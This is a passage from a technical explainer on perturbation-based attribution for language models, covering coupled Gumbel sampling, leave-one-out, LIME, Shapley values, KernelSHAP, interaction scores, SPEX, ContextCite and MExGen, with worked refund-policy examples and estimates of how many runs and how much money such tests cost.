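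In a clinical example, Rauba and colleagues listed the five words with the largest effects and found that none of the effects was significant. They conclude that the model's recommendations were stable, but averaging the p-values weakens this conclusion. If three synonyms have p-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.37, even though the first synonym clearly changed the answers.

Rauba and colleagues also ranked words by their effect on different models, and the rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14. They attribute such low correlations to differences between the models. Rankings that are mostly noise would also correlate poorly, so it would help to know how well the rankings from two runs of the same model agree.

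### Reusing the same random draws

Another way to deal with sampling noise is to give both runs the same luck. In coupled sampling, the tester records the random numbers that the software used to pick tokens for the original prompt, and reuses them for the changed one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* with a procedure known as the Gumbel-max trick:

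next token = the token t with the largest log P(t) + gₜ

Each gₜ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. This method picks every token with exactly its usual probability, but all the randomness comes from the g values, which the tester can save. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes generating alternative versions of students' writing by changing the model's input and reusing the same g values.

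In the running example, independent draws turn a "yes" into a "no" in 14.25% of pairs and a "no" into a "yes" in 4.25%. With shared draws, 10% of pairs go from "yes" to "no", which equals the fall in the probability of a "yes", and none go the other way. The difference between the two runs also varies less, so the tester needs about half as many pairs for the same precision. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used shared draws to compare different models on the same prompts, and report in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that they reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

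The tester needs control over the random draws, which ordinary black-box access does not include, and both runs must use the same draw at each position. If both runs start at the first word of the answer, the same random seed is enough. If the tester edits the middle of an answer and regenerates the rest, the software has to restore the original draw for each position. Once the two texts diverge, the model is choosing among different continuations in each run, so sharing the draws holds less and less constant. Chatzi and colleagues renamed the heroine of a generated story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. The next sentence stayed the same, but the story ended with a reunion with a lost love instead of a bitter loss.

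Reusing the same random draws can reveal an effect that comparing averages would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people, and the median income was the same for men and women. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the original draws. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women changed to men.

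## Scoring the parts of an input by removing them

A common way to find out which parts of an input mattered most to the output is to remove parts and measure how the output changes. Testers use the results to give each part an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed. The parts can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 published methods differ in only three choices: how they remove parts, which output they track, and how they summarise the results as scores. All the summaries are calculated from values of v(S), the output, expressed as a number, when only the parts in the set S remain in the input.

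Suppose a customer tells a shop two things about her kettle: it is faulty, and she bought it 20 days ago. The shop's model has a refund policy in its prompt. Under the "or" policy, the shop refunds kettles that are faulty or less than 30 days old. Under the "and" policy, it refunds only kettles that are both. The tester deletes one or both clues, leaves the policy in place, and records 1 if the model grants the refund and 0 if it refuses. A model that follows its policy and refuses when it lacks the facts would produce these values:

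| Clues left in the prompt | "Or" policy | "And" policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0 |
| Bought 20 days ago | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The tester has already chosen how to remove the clues and what to track, which leaves only the summary to choose.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest summary removes one part at a time. The tester runs the model on the full input, then removes part i alone, runs the model again, and subtracts:

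aᵢ = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

The tester then puts part i back and moves on to the next one, so an input with n parts takes n + 1 runs. Li and colleagues scored deleted words similarly, but used relative changes and averaged them over many sentences.

Under the "or" policy, each clue scores 1 − 1 = 0, because the other clue is enough for a refund. Under the "and" policy, each scores 1 − 0 = 1. The two clues together raise the output from 0 to 1 in both cases, but their scores add up to 0 under the "or" policy and 2 under the "and" policy.

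Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the "or" case with a small neural network. When both of its inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. They warn that methods which change one input at a time may therefore underestimate an input's importance. In a long prompt, such methods could underestimate the importance of any fact that the user states twice.

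### LIME

A tester can reveal such duplicates by removing several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this in a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), four years before Ribeiro's work on CheckList. For text, it works as follows:

1. The program picks a random number of words and removes that many, chosen at random.
2. It runs the model on what remains and records the output.
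3. It repeats this many times, often thousands.
4. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words remain. Each word's coefficient in the formula is its score.

The fit chooses the coefficients b₀ to bₙ that minimise

Σ π(z) × [v(z) − (b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ)]²

where the sum runs over the sampled versions z, and zᵢ is 1 if word i remains and 0 if not. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the version and the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. To keep the explanation readable, LIME also limits how many words can have a non-zero coefficient.

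The scores depend on the weights. Suppose the tester fits the formula to all four versions of the kettle prompt, without limiting the number of coefficients, and gives a weight of 1 to the version with both clues, 0.5 to each version with one, and 0.1 to the version with neither. Each clue then scores 0.2 under the "or" policy and 0.8 under the "and" policy. As the weight of the version with neither clue approaches zero, these scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 0 for "or" and 1 for "and".

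Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but for one message LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

A linear formula may fit badly if the model's output is not roughly a sum of separate effects from the parts of the input, even when the input is changed only slightly. A tester can check the fit by measuring how well the formula predicts the outputs it was fitted to.

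### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lloyd Shapley published a formula in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Applied to a prompt, it treats the parts as members of the group and the model's output as the earnings:

1. The tester removes every part and chooses an order in which to put them back.
2. The tester restores the parts one at a time and records how much the output changes when part i returns.
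3. The tester repeats this for every possible order. The average change for part i is its Shapley value.

As a formula, this is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks part i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come back before i.

Under the "or" policy, restoring the first clue raises the output from 0 to 1, and restoring the second adds nothing. Under the "and" policy, only restoring the second clue raises the output from 0 to 1. Each clue comes first in half the orders, so its Shapley value is ½ under both policies.

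Shapley values always add up to v(all parts) − v(none). Parts with identical effects get equal scores, and a part that never changes the output gets zero. If the tracked output is the sum of two others, each part's score is the sum of its scores for those two. Covert and colleagues explain that Shapley's formula is the only one with all these properties, and they consider it the most complete of the summaries they compare.

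Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this approach as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. In one example, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. They asked 30 people to divide the score of a patient with both symptoms between the two. The answers matched the Shapley values, which are 1 for each symptom, much more closely than they matched the results of the other methods tested.

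Shapley values are a natural way to share out credit, but they don't predict what would happen if the patient's fever went away. Removing the fever would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, so the fever's leave-one-out score is −3. Leave-one-out is the better choice for measuring the effect of one specific change, even though Shapley values have more attractive mathematical properties.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every subset of the parts, which means more than a billion runs for a 30-word prompt. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates them by using the same kind of regression as LIME. They proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit covers every subset, has no limit on the number of words, and gives each subset the weight

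π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, which forces the formula to match the model's output on both. In the kettle example, this makes the two coefficients add up to 1, and because the clues have identical effects, each gets ½.

In practice, KernelSHAP fits the formula to a random sample of subsets. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating Shapley values, notes that a large number such as a million can replace the infinite weights.

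KernelSHAP and LIME weight the same runs differently. For a four-word input, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to each version that keeps one word or three, and 0.125 to each version that keeps two. KernelSHAP therefore gives a version with almost everything removed as much weight as one that is nearly intact, whereas LIME gives it less. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights significantly affects the scores when the effects of an input's parts don't simply add up. If LIME and KernelSHAP give a word different scores, the cause may be their weights rather than an error in either method.

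### What single scores hide

The Shapley values in the kettle example are the same under both policies, although the policies treat the clues in opposite ways. The difference is in the interaction between the clues, the part of their joint effect that isn't the sum of their separate effects:

I = v(both clues) − v(faulty) − v(20 days) + v(neither)

Under the "or" policy this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and under the "and" policy it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains that a negative value indicates that the clues are redundant, and a positive value indicates that they complement each other.

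| Summary | "Or" policy | "And" policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each clue | 0 | 1 |
| LIME score of each clue, with the weights above | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each clue | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction between the clues | −1 | +1 |

Leave-one-out distinguishes the two policies in this example, but it would also give a score of 0 to a clue that the model ignored. The interaction term avoids this confusion because it would be 0 only for the ignored clue.

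In a longer prompt, the interaction between two parts can depend on which other parts remain. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages it over every set S that lacks both parts:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

Researchers disagree about how to define interaction scores. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out that natural extensions of Shapley's properties no longer determine a single formula. With the index above, the scores also need not add up to the total effect. In the "or" case, the two Shapley values and the interaction add up to ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, although the clues together raise the output by 1.

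Tsai and colleagues propose another index, which scores single parts and combinations together by finding the values that best approximate the model's outputs. With two clues, the approximation is exact. Each clue scores 1 and the pair scores −1 under the "or" policy, while each clue scores 0 and the pair scores 1 under the "and" policy, so the scores add up to 1 in both cases. The drawback is that a clue's own score now depends on whether the tester also asked for interactions.

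Interactions are common in ordinary language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a model's classification of the sentence from positive to negative. Methods that score single words therefore give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which could mislead a reader into thinking the model treats "fails" as praise. An interaction score instead identifies "never fails" as a combination.

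A 1,000-word prompt has almost 500,000 pairs of words, so SPEX and its faster successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), search for the few combinations that matter instead of scoring all of them. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by hiding random parts of inputs and using the scores to predict the outputs. On long inputs, these predictions were up to 20% better than those from single-part scores. They use "faithfulness" to mean how well the scores predict outputs for inputs with parts hidden. A formula could predict those outputs well without resembling the process that produced the original answer.

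### Choosing how to remove and what to track

The formulas for these scores don't specify how to remove a part. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes three common ways to fill the gap: with a fixed value, with values drawn at random from a dataset, or with values that fit the rest of the input. For text, these might be a blank, a random word, and a word that a language model predicts. When the fill is random, v(S) is the average output over many fills.

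Covert and colleagues compared 30 combinations of methods for removing facts and for summarizing the effects as scores. They tested these on a model that used 12 facts about a person to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000, and scored the facts for 256 people. Replacing removed facts with fixed defaults, or with values drawn evenly from the possible range, produced very different scores from the other removal methods. Two studies can therefore report different "Shapley values" for the same model and input if they remove facts differently.

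A replacement that fits the context avoids the unnatural text that a gap produces, but it can give credit to the wrong word. Suppose a model reads only the pronoun in "Mrs Lee wants her money back" and outputs 1 for "her" and 0 for "his". If the tester removes both "Mrs" and "her", the program that fills the gaps chooses "her" half the time, so the average output is 0.5. If either word remains, the program restores the other and the output is 1. The Shapley value of "Mrs" is then

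½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

and the value of "her" is also 0.25, although the model ignores "Mrs" completely. "Mrs" gets credit because it helps the program guess the pronoun. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of removal can make a part look important when the model doesn't use it, and suggest other kinds for testers who want to know how a model calculates its output.

The choice of which output to track can reverse the sign of a score. Li and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct label, so "best" had a negative score in a review that used it sarcastically. A tester who tracked the probability of "positive" would have given the same word a positive score. Scores based only on the final answer are much rougher, as the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, because they miss small shifts, just as the flip rate does.

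### The apple in the pencil box

PIZZA, an open-source program from the AI interpretability company Leap, scores each token of a prompt given to a generative model. It deletes or replaces tokens, one at a time or in groups, and measures how much the probability or meaning of the model's answer changes. It needs only black-box access to the model.

Leap demonstrated PIZZA on a question that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and John then enters the room. The question is what John thinks is in the box, and the prompt ends with the instruction "Answer in 1 word." John can see only the label, so the correct answer is "pencils".

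Leap concluded from the scores that the request for a one-word answer mattered more than the contents of the box. The four tokens of "Answer in 1 word" scored 0.14, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.31, a total of 0.98. But "apple" scored 0.36, the highest of any single token, so the conclusion holds only if one adds up the request's scores.

Adding PIZZA's scores together is risky because they come from removing tokens or chunks of text, as in leave-one-out. Such scores can add up to 0 or 2 when the true joint effect is 1, as in the kettle example. If GPT-3.5 needed all four tokens to understand the request, each would get credit for the whole effect and the total would be too large. A fairer comparison would remove the entire request in one run and "apple" in another.

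Leap tried changing the request, and the answer improved. This supports its conclusion more directly than the scores do, although a single better answer could be due to chance. The improvement would also make sense if GPT-3.5 needed to work through what John could see before answering, but the scores do not test that explanation.

The scores also look more precise than they are. Every token of the label "pencils" scored 0.09, as did several words around it, probably because PIZZA can score large chunks first and divide only those with a strong effect. Each token in an undivided chunk gets the chunk's score, whatever its own effect.

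### When the output is a long text

A refund decision is easy to turn into a number, but a letter explaining the decision isn't. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that does this a scalarizer. If the tester has token probabilities, the function can measure how likely the model still is to write its original output y after a change to the input x:

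S(x) = (1/L) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens in the original output and yₜ is the token at position t. Each part's leave-one-out score is how much S falls when the tester removes that part. LIME and Shapley values can also use S.

If the tester sees only text, the model must write a new output for each changed input, and the function measures how similar that output is to the original one. It can compare their embeddings, for example, or use a second model to judge whether one text follows from the other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these text-only measures gave explanations close to those based on probabilities, depending on the model and the task.

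Researchers applied the method to summaries of news articles. In one case, it traced the word "motorway" in the summary to "M54", the name of a British road, in the article. A search for words that appear in both texts would have missed this link. To keep long inputs manageable, the researchers scored whole sentences first and then divided only the important ones into phrases or words.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME by fitting the linear formula to a distance between the model's outputs for the original and changed prompts. Dehghani applied this method to GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5. Like JSD, this distance does not show the direction of a change, so a word that makes replies more generous can score the same as one that makes them less generous.

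A single score for a whole letter can also hide the part that matters. If removing "faulty" only changes "We will refund you" to "We will not refund you", removing the customer's name might change more words and so produce a higher score.

The alternative is to score every input token separately for every output token. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes this for the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens. An answer of six tokens would produce 48 scores. The tester first scores the input for the output token "No", then adds "No" to the prompt and scores the input again for the next token, keeping "No" unchanged.

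Keeping the earlier output fixed affects what the later scores mean. If a shop's reply begins "Yes, you can have a refund", the word "Yes" makes "refund" likely even after the tester removes the clue about the fault. The clue may have a high score for "Yes" and a score near zero for "refund", although the model would not have written "refund" without it. A tester who looks only at the column for "refund" would miss the clue's influence.

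### Does a high score mean that the model used the word?

People often read a high attribution score as evidence that the model used that word to produce its answer. The argument has three premises:

1. Removing the word changed the output in the runs that produced the score.
2. The output changed because the word's information was missing, and not because of a side effect such as unnatural text.
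3. The word had the same role in the original run as in the runs that produced the score.

The "or" policy is a counterexample to the third premise when the score is a Shapley value. Suppose a program follows this policy by checking for a fault first, granting the refund if it finds one, and checking the date only if it doesn't. When the customer mentions both, the program never checks the date. But the date's Shapley value is ½, all of which comes from the order in which the tester restores the date before the fault.

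Another program might check the date first, and a third might always check both. All three produce the same output for every combination of clues, so they get the same scores. Lin and colleagues show that every removal-based method gives the same scores to two models that produce the same output for every possible input, however differently the models work inside.

The third premise is more likely to hold with leave-one-out, which compares the original run with a run missing only the word being scored. If the second premise also holds, a nonzero score shows that the output would have been different without the word. Covert and colleagues connect this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If an effect occurs in only one of two cases, and the cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is at least part of the cause.

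A leave-one-out score of zero is weaker evidence. To conclude from it that the model ignored a word, we must assume that removing any word the model used would change the output. This assumption also fails for the "or" policy. The program that looks for a fault first does use the word "faulty", but the word's score is zero because without it the program would have found the date and granted the refund anyway. Similarly, if an AI agent has two sufficient reasons for an action, a test that removes one motive at a time can miss the agent's real motive.

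A tester who suspects that two clues are redundant can remove both at once. Under the "or" policy, the answer then changes from "yes" to "no". This shows that the model relied on at least one of the clues, but not which one.

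## What these tests cost, and why they became popular

Testing how a model's answer changes when two clues are removed from a short question takes a handful of runs, which anyone can do in a chat window. These tests became popular because they are easy to start. But finding out which of the 200 words in a customer's letter affected the answer can take tens of thousands of runs, and much of the recent research on these tests is about reducing that number.

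### Why people choose these tests

The main attraction of these tests is that a tester doesn't need access to the model's internals. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, note that perturbation methods only have to run the model repeatedly, whereas gradient methods need its weights. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, point out that companies offer most high-performing models only through closed interfaces, which rules out gradient methods. A tester can also send the same pair of prompts to several companies' models and compare the results directly.

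The results are also easy to read. Rauba and colleagues designed DBSA, with its shaded prompts, for people without specialised knowledge. Anyone who doubts a score can look at what the model wrote when the input changed. Bau Lab treats removing words as the "ground truth" for checking scores from faster methods.

Asking the model which parts of the prompt it relied on would take less computation. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that scores from removing text were better than such self-explanations at identifying the parts whose removal changed the output most, even when the self-explanations came from DeepSeek-V3, a powerful model. Scores based on removal have an advantage here because the comparison also uses removal to evaluate them, but the effect of removal is what matters to a tester who wants to know what the output depends on.

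The table compares removing words with three methods that work inside the model. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as blank text, to the real one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into features that people may be able to recognise.

| Method | What the tester needs | Work for one input |
|---|---|---|
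| Removing words one at a time | A way to send inputs and read outputs | One run per word, plus the original |
| Gradients | The model's weights | One pass forwards and one backwards through the network, or about 50 to 300 passes for integrated gradients |
| Activation patching | The ability to read and overwrite activations | One run to store activations, then one for each part of the network under test |
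| Sparse autoencoder | The model's activations, and a second network trained on many of them | One run, once the second network exists |

Removing words is therefore easy to set up but slow to run. Bau Lab rates simple gradients as fast, word removal as very slow and Shapley values as extremely slow. Methods that work inside the model can also need many runs. *ProxySPEX* switched off random sets of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Llama 3.1 8B. Its 5,000 tests took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor.

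### Ready-made software

Free software has made these tests easier to run. Captum, an open-source library from Meta, includes leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values for text generators. Miglani and colleagues demonstrate it by having a model complete a short description of Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, with a list of his hobbies. The user marks the name, city, state, job and pronoun as the parts to score, and supplies replacements such as "Sarah" and "Seattle". In their example, "Dave" and "His" made the model more likely to continue with golf and less likely to continue with cooking.

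*Inseq* (2023) introduced a similar toolkit for models that translate, write code or hold conversations. It includes LIME and word removal, but Miglani and colleagues describe it as focused mainly on gradient-based methods. The models that Bau Lab lists as supported are open ones, such as GPT-2 and Llama. Captum's standard scores require the probability of the output but not the model's weights. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore consider Captum's version of LIME unsuitable for services that return only text, and have released their own code for such services.

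Software makes scores easy to produce, but they can still be hard to explain. Miglani and colleagues used Captum on a prompt with four correctly labelled film reviews, followed by a favourable review for the model to classify. All four examples made the correct answer, "Positive", less likely, and the largest drop came from an example that was itself a favourable review. The scores don't show why the examples had these effects.

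### Counting the runs

For a 200-word letter, leave-one-out takes 201 runs, and exact Shapley values would take 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If the tester groups the words into ten sentences, leave-one-out takes 11 runs and exact Shapley values take 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Estimating Shapley values from a sample of subsets, as KernelSHAP does, takes far fewer model calls than using every subset. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum at a couple of hundred calls. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that estimates for text classifiers became stable only with more than 2,000 samples, and that longer texts need more. A tester who stops at 200 may get different scores when repeating the test.

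Scoring groups of words instead of individual tokens loses detail, but the detail may not be necessary. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) scores meaningful segments of a prompt. In one example, where the model had to write code, two segments received over 78% of the total credit, so a programmer could see what mattered without a score for every token.

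### Sampling multiplies the count

These counts assume that one run is enough to measure the output for each version. This is true if the service reveals the probability of a one-word answer. If it returns only sampled text, the tester has to run each version many times. For a yes-or-no answer, a standard formula gives the approximate number of runs per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

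Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "yes" before and after the edit. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if an edit has no effect, 5% of tests will still show one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. The expression in square brackets measures random variation, which is greatest when the probabilities are near 50%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between p₁ and p₂, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

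Detecting a fall from 65% to 35% takes about 40 runs of each version, and detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385. In the refund example, where replacing "her" with "him" lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.84, the tester would need about 490 runs of each version.

Leave-one-out on the 200-word letter takes 77,385 runs, at 385 runs per version. Even this is too few for a reliable list of influential words. If none of the 200 words had any effect, about ten would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 200 reduces the chance of any false positive to about 5%, but the test then needs roughly 1,000 runs per version, or 200,000 in total.

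DBSA is simple to use, and Rauba and colleagues call it "lightweight". But testing three synonyms for each of 200 words, with 20 answers per version including the original, would take 12,020 answers. Rauba and colleagues found that comparisons between models fluctuated with few samples and stabilized with more, but they give no rule for choosing the number in advance.

### From runs to money

Prices vary by model and change often, so this example uses invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The letter and its instructions take 300 tokens, and the answer takes five. Each run costs about $0.0003, and all 77,385 runs cost about $25. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total rises to about $410. The length of the output can therefore affect the cost more than the length of the letter.

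These tests become expensive for long documents. A 50,000-token report with 2,000 sentences costs $0.05 to process once at these prices. Removing its sentences one at a time would cost about $100, even with a single run per version.

Some of this processing is repeated, because most of the text is the same in every run. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes how to avoid this by storing the model's intermediate calculations for the part of the prompt that all versions share and processing only what comes after it. The shared part has to come first, so this saves a lot of computation when the edits are near the end of the prompt but almost none when they are near the beginning.

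### ContextCite: assuming that few sentences matter

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a model's response to the documents in its prompt, and reduces the number of runs by testing many sentences at once. In each of a few dozen runs, it removes about half of the sentences and measures how likely the model still is to write its original response. As in LIME, the removals are random and the scores are the weights of a linear formula fitted to the results, but every run counts equally, however much text is missing.

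The fit chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σⱼ [log-odds of the response in run j − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if sentence i remains in run j and 0 if not. The last term penalises non-zero weights, so most sentences get a score of exactly zero.

In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least 98 runs to find 98 weights, but if only k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log(d), so adding irrelevant sentences requires few extra runs. For the 2,000-sentence report, 100 runs would cost about $2.50 at the invented prices, because each run includes about half of the text. The tester can also reuse the same runs to trace every statement in the response.

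Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and questions about documents. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that don't remove text. In another test, they hid an attacker's instructions in a document. When the attack worked, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

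Using fewer runs depends on two assumptions: that only a few sentences matter, and that their effects roughly add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the second to fail when many sentences repeat the same information. If five sentences state the same fact, random removal deletes all five in only one of every 32 runs on average. There is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs deletes all five, and then the scores can't show that the response depended on the fact. The assumption that only a few parts matter holds less well for single words. ContextCite still did as well as the alternatives when it scored words, but its predictions were less accurate, and it may need more runs.

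A user can check the formula by setting aside a few runs and seeing how well it predicts them. This check won't catch every problem. Suppose a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", and the birth year comes from a document. When the first sentence is held fixed, the age follows from it, so the document may get no credit for the age.

### MExGen: starting with large pieces

MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used on news summaries, saves runs by scoring large units first and dividing only the most important ones. For a 200-word letter of ten equal sentences, scoring each sentence with leave-one-out takes 11 runs. Scoring each of the 40 words in the top two sentences adds 40 runs, for a total of 51, compared with 201 for scoring every word in the letter.

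MExGen can also use a version of LIME that makes five or ten runs per unit, whereas ordinary LIME makes thousands of runs by default. This version removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the changed inputs close to the original. A third option estimates Shapley values by removing only a unit and its near neighbours. For all three options, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

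Starting with large pieces works only if the important words are in sentences that get high scores. If the customer mentions the fault in two sentences, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero under leave-one-out and MExGen never tests the words inside them. A sentence can also score zero because one phrase in it favours a refund and another counts equally against it. The neighbour method removes only neighbouring text, so if a contract defines "defect" on its first page and uses the word on its last, the method won't reveal how the two passages work together.

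### SPEX and ProxySPEX: searching for strong combinations

Scores for single parts can miss such combinations. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues developed to find them, relies on the observation that only a small number usually have a strong effect. It describes the output for any set S of removed parts as a sum:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T)

Each combination T of parts has one coefficient F(T), and |S∩T| is the number of parts in T that are missing. With 100 parts, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but most are close to zero.

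SPEX finds the strong combinations by borrowing from error-correcting codes, which are used to send messages over noisy channels. It chooses which parts to remove so that the outputs sort all the combinations into 256 groups, in three different ways. If a group contains only one strong combination, the pattern of outputs shows which one it is. The number of runs rises with the logarithm of the number of parts, so going from 100 parts to 1,000 raises it by only half. But according to *ProxySPEX*, even 100 parts require about 20,000 runs when searching for combinations of up to five.

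Kang and colleagues tried SPEX on a changed version of the trolley problem, the moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. By Shapley value, the two uses of "trolley" were the most harmful words. SPEX found a harmful combination of both uses with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar problem instead of the changed one.

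SPEX can fail if many combinations matter, because then several strong ones end up in the same group. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of runs may still be too high for many uses.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate predictions. It also assumes that strong combinations are built from smaller strong ones. In samples from two tasks, more than 80% of the combinations made by dropping one part from a strong combination were also strong. ProxySPEX removes random parts of the input, runs the model, and trains a series of small decision trees to predict the outputs. It then extracts the important combinations from the trees. The speedup was smaller than the reduction in runs, at about three times for a small text classifier and five times for a larger model that handles images and text.

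The trees did worse in simulations where a combination had a strong effect but none of its parts did. Double negation could produce this pattern in real text. If removing either of two negatives reverses the answer and removing both restores it, neither negative has any effect on average, so the trees have little basis for finding the pair.

### Running the test on a substitute

Another way to save money is to run the tests on a smaller model in place of the expensive one. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes a response from a large model, then measures how removals affect the probability of that response in a smaller open model. The open model also provides probabilities, which the large model's owner may not reveal. The scores are useful only if the two models depend on the same parts of the input. *AttriBoT* (2024), which uses the same idea to speed up leave-one-out, finds that smaller substitutes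 reproduce the original model's scores less accurately. Rauba and colleagues' rankings of influential words for GPT-4 had correlations of only −0.07 to 0.04 with those for five smaller models, although sampling noise may account for part of the disagreement.

Rezaee and colleagues train a separate program on many of a model's prompts and responses. The trained program then scores the sentences of a new prompt without running the model. They describe the result as observational, not causal. The program uses what it learned from other prompts to estimate which sentences probably mattered, and it doesn't test that estimate by changing the new prompt.

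*MaxShapley* (2025) scores the sources behind an AI search answer by splitting the answer into key points and asking a language model how well each source supports them. On one dataset, KernelSHAP used at least 15 times as many tokens to identify the relevant sources equally well. But a source can support an answer that the model learned in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish between sources that support a statement and sources that caused the model to write it.

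### The cost of designing a test

Reducing the compute a test needs doesn't make it easier to interpret, because someone still has to choose the edits, decide what each should leave unchanged, and check that it does so. In the example about Dave, replacing "Palm" alone would produce a Florida city that doesn't exist, and replacing the whole city name but not the state could put Seattle in Florida. Captum lets the user group the city and state so that they change together, but the user has to notice the problem. Miglani and colleagues leave automating the choice of parts and replacements to future work.

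This labour can easily cost more than the runs. At three minutes per edit, a person needs ten hours to check 200 edits, while the 77,385 short runs in the earlier example cost about $25. Reading the results also takes time, and Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand can be slow.

With 800 runs, a tester could collect 400 answers to each version of one refund question, or one answer to each version of 400 different questions. The second plan gives a much better estimate of how gender affects refunds in general, because the effect may vary from question to question. The runs cost about the same under both plans, but the second requires the tester to write and check 400 pairs of questions instead of one.

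## Answers that change when only the wording or layout changes

Suppose a shop replaces the colons in its refund prompt with dashes. The customers' cases and the returns policy haven't changed, so the model's decisions shouldn't change either. If the output changes under a meaning-preserving perturbation like this one, researchers call it prompt sensitivity. The problem became well known in 2023 and 2024, when several groups reported that trivial edits could raise or lower a model's test score by tens of percentage points. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of that variation came from the models and how much from the methods used to score their answers.

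### Colons, spaces and capital letters

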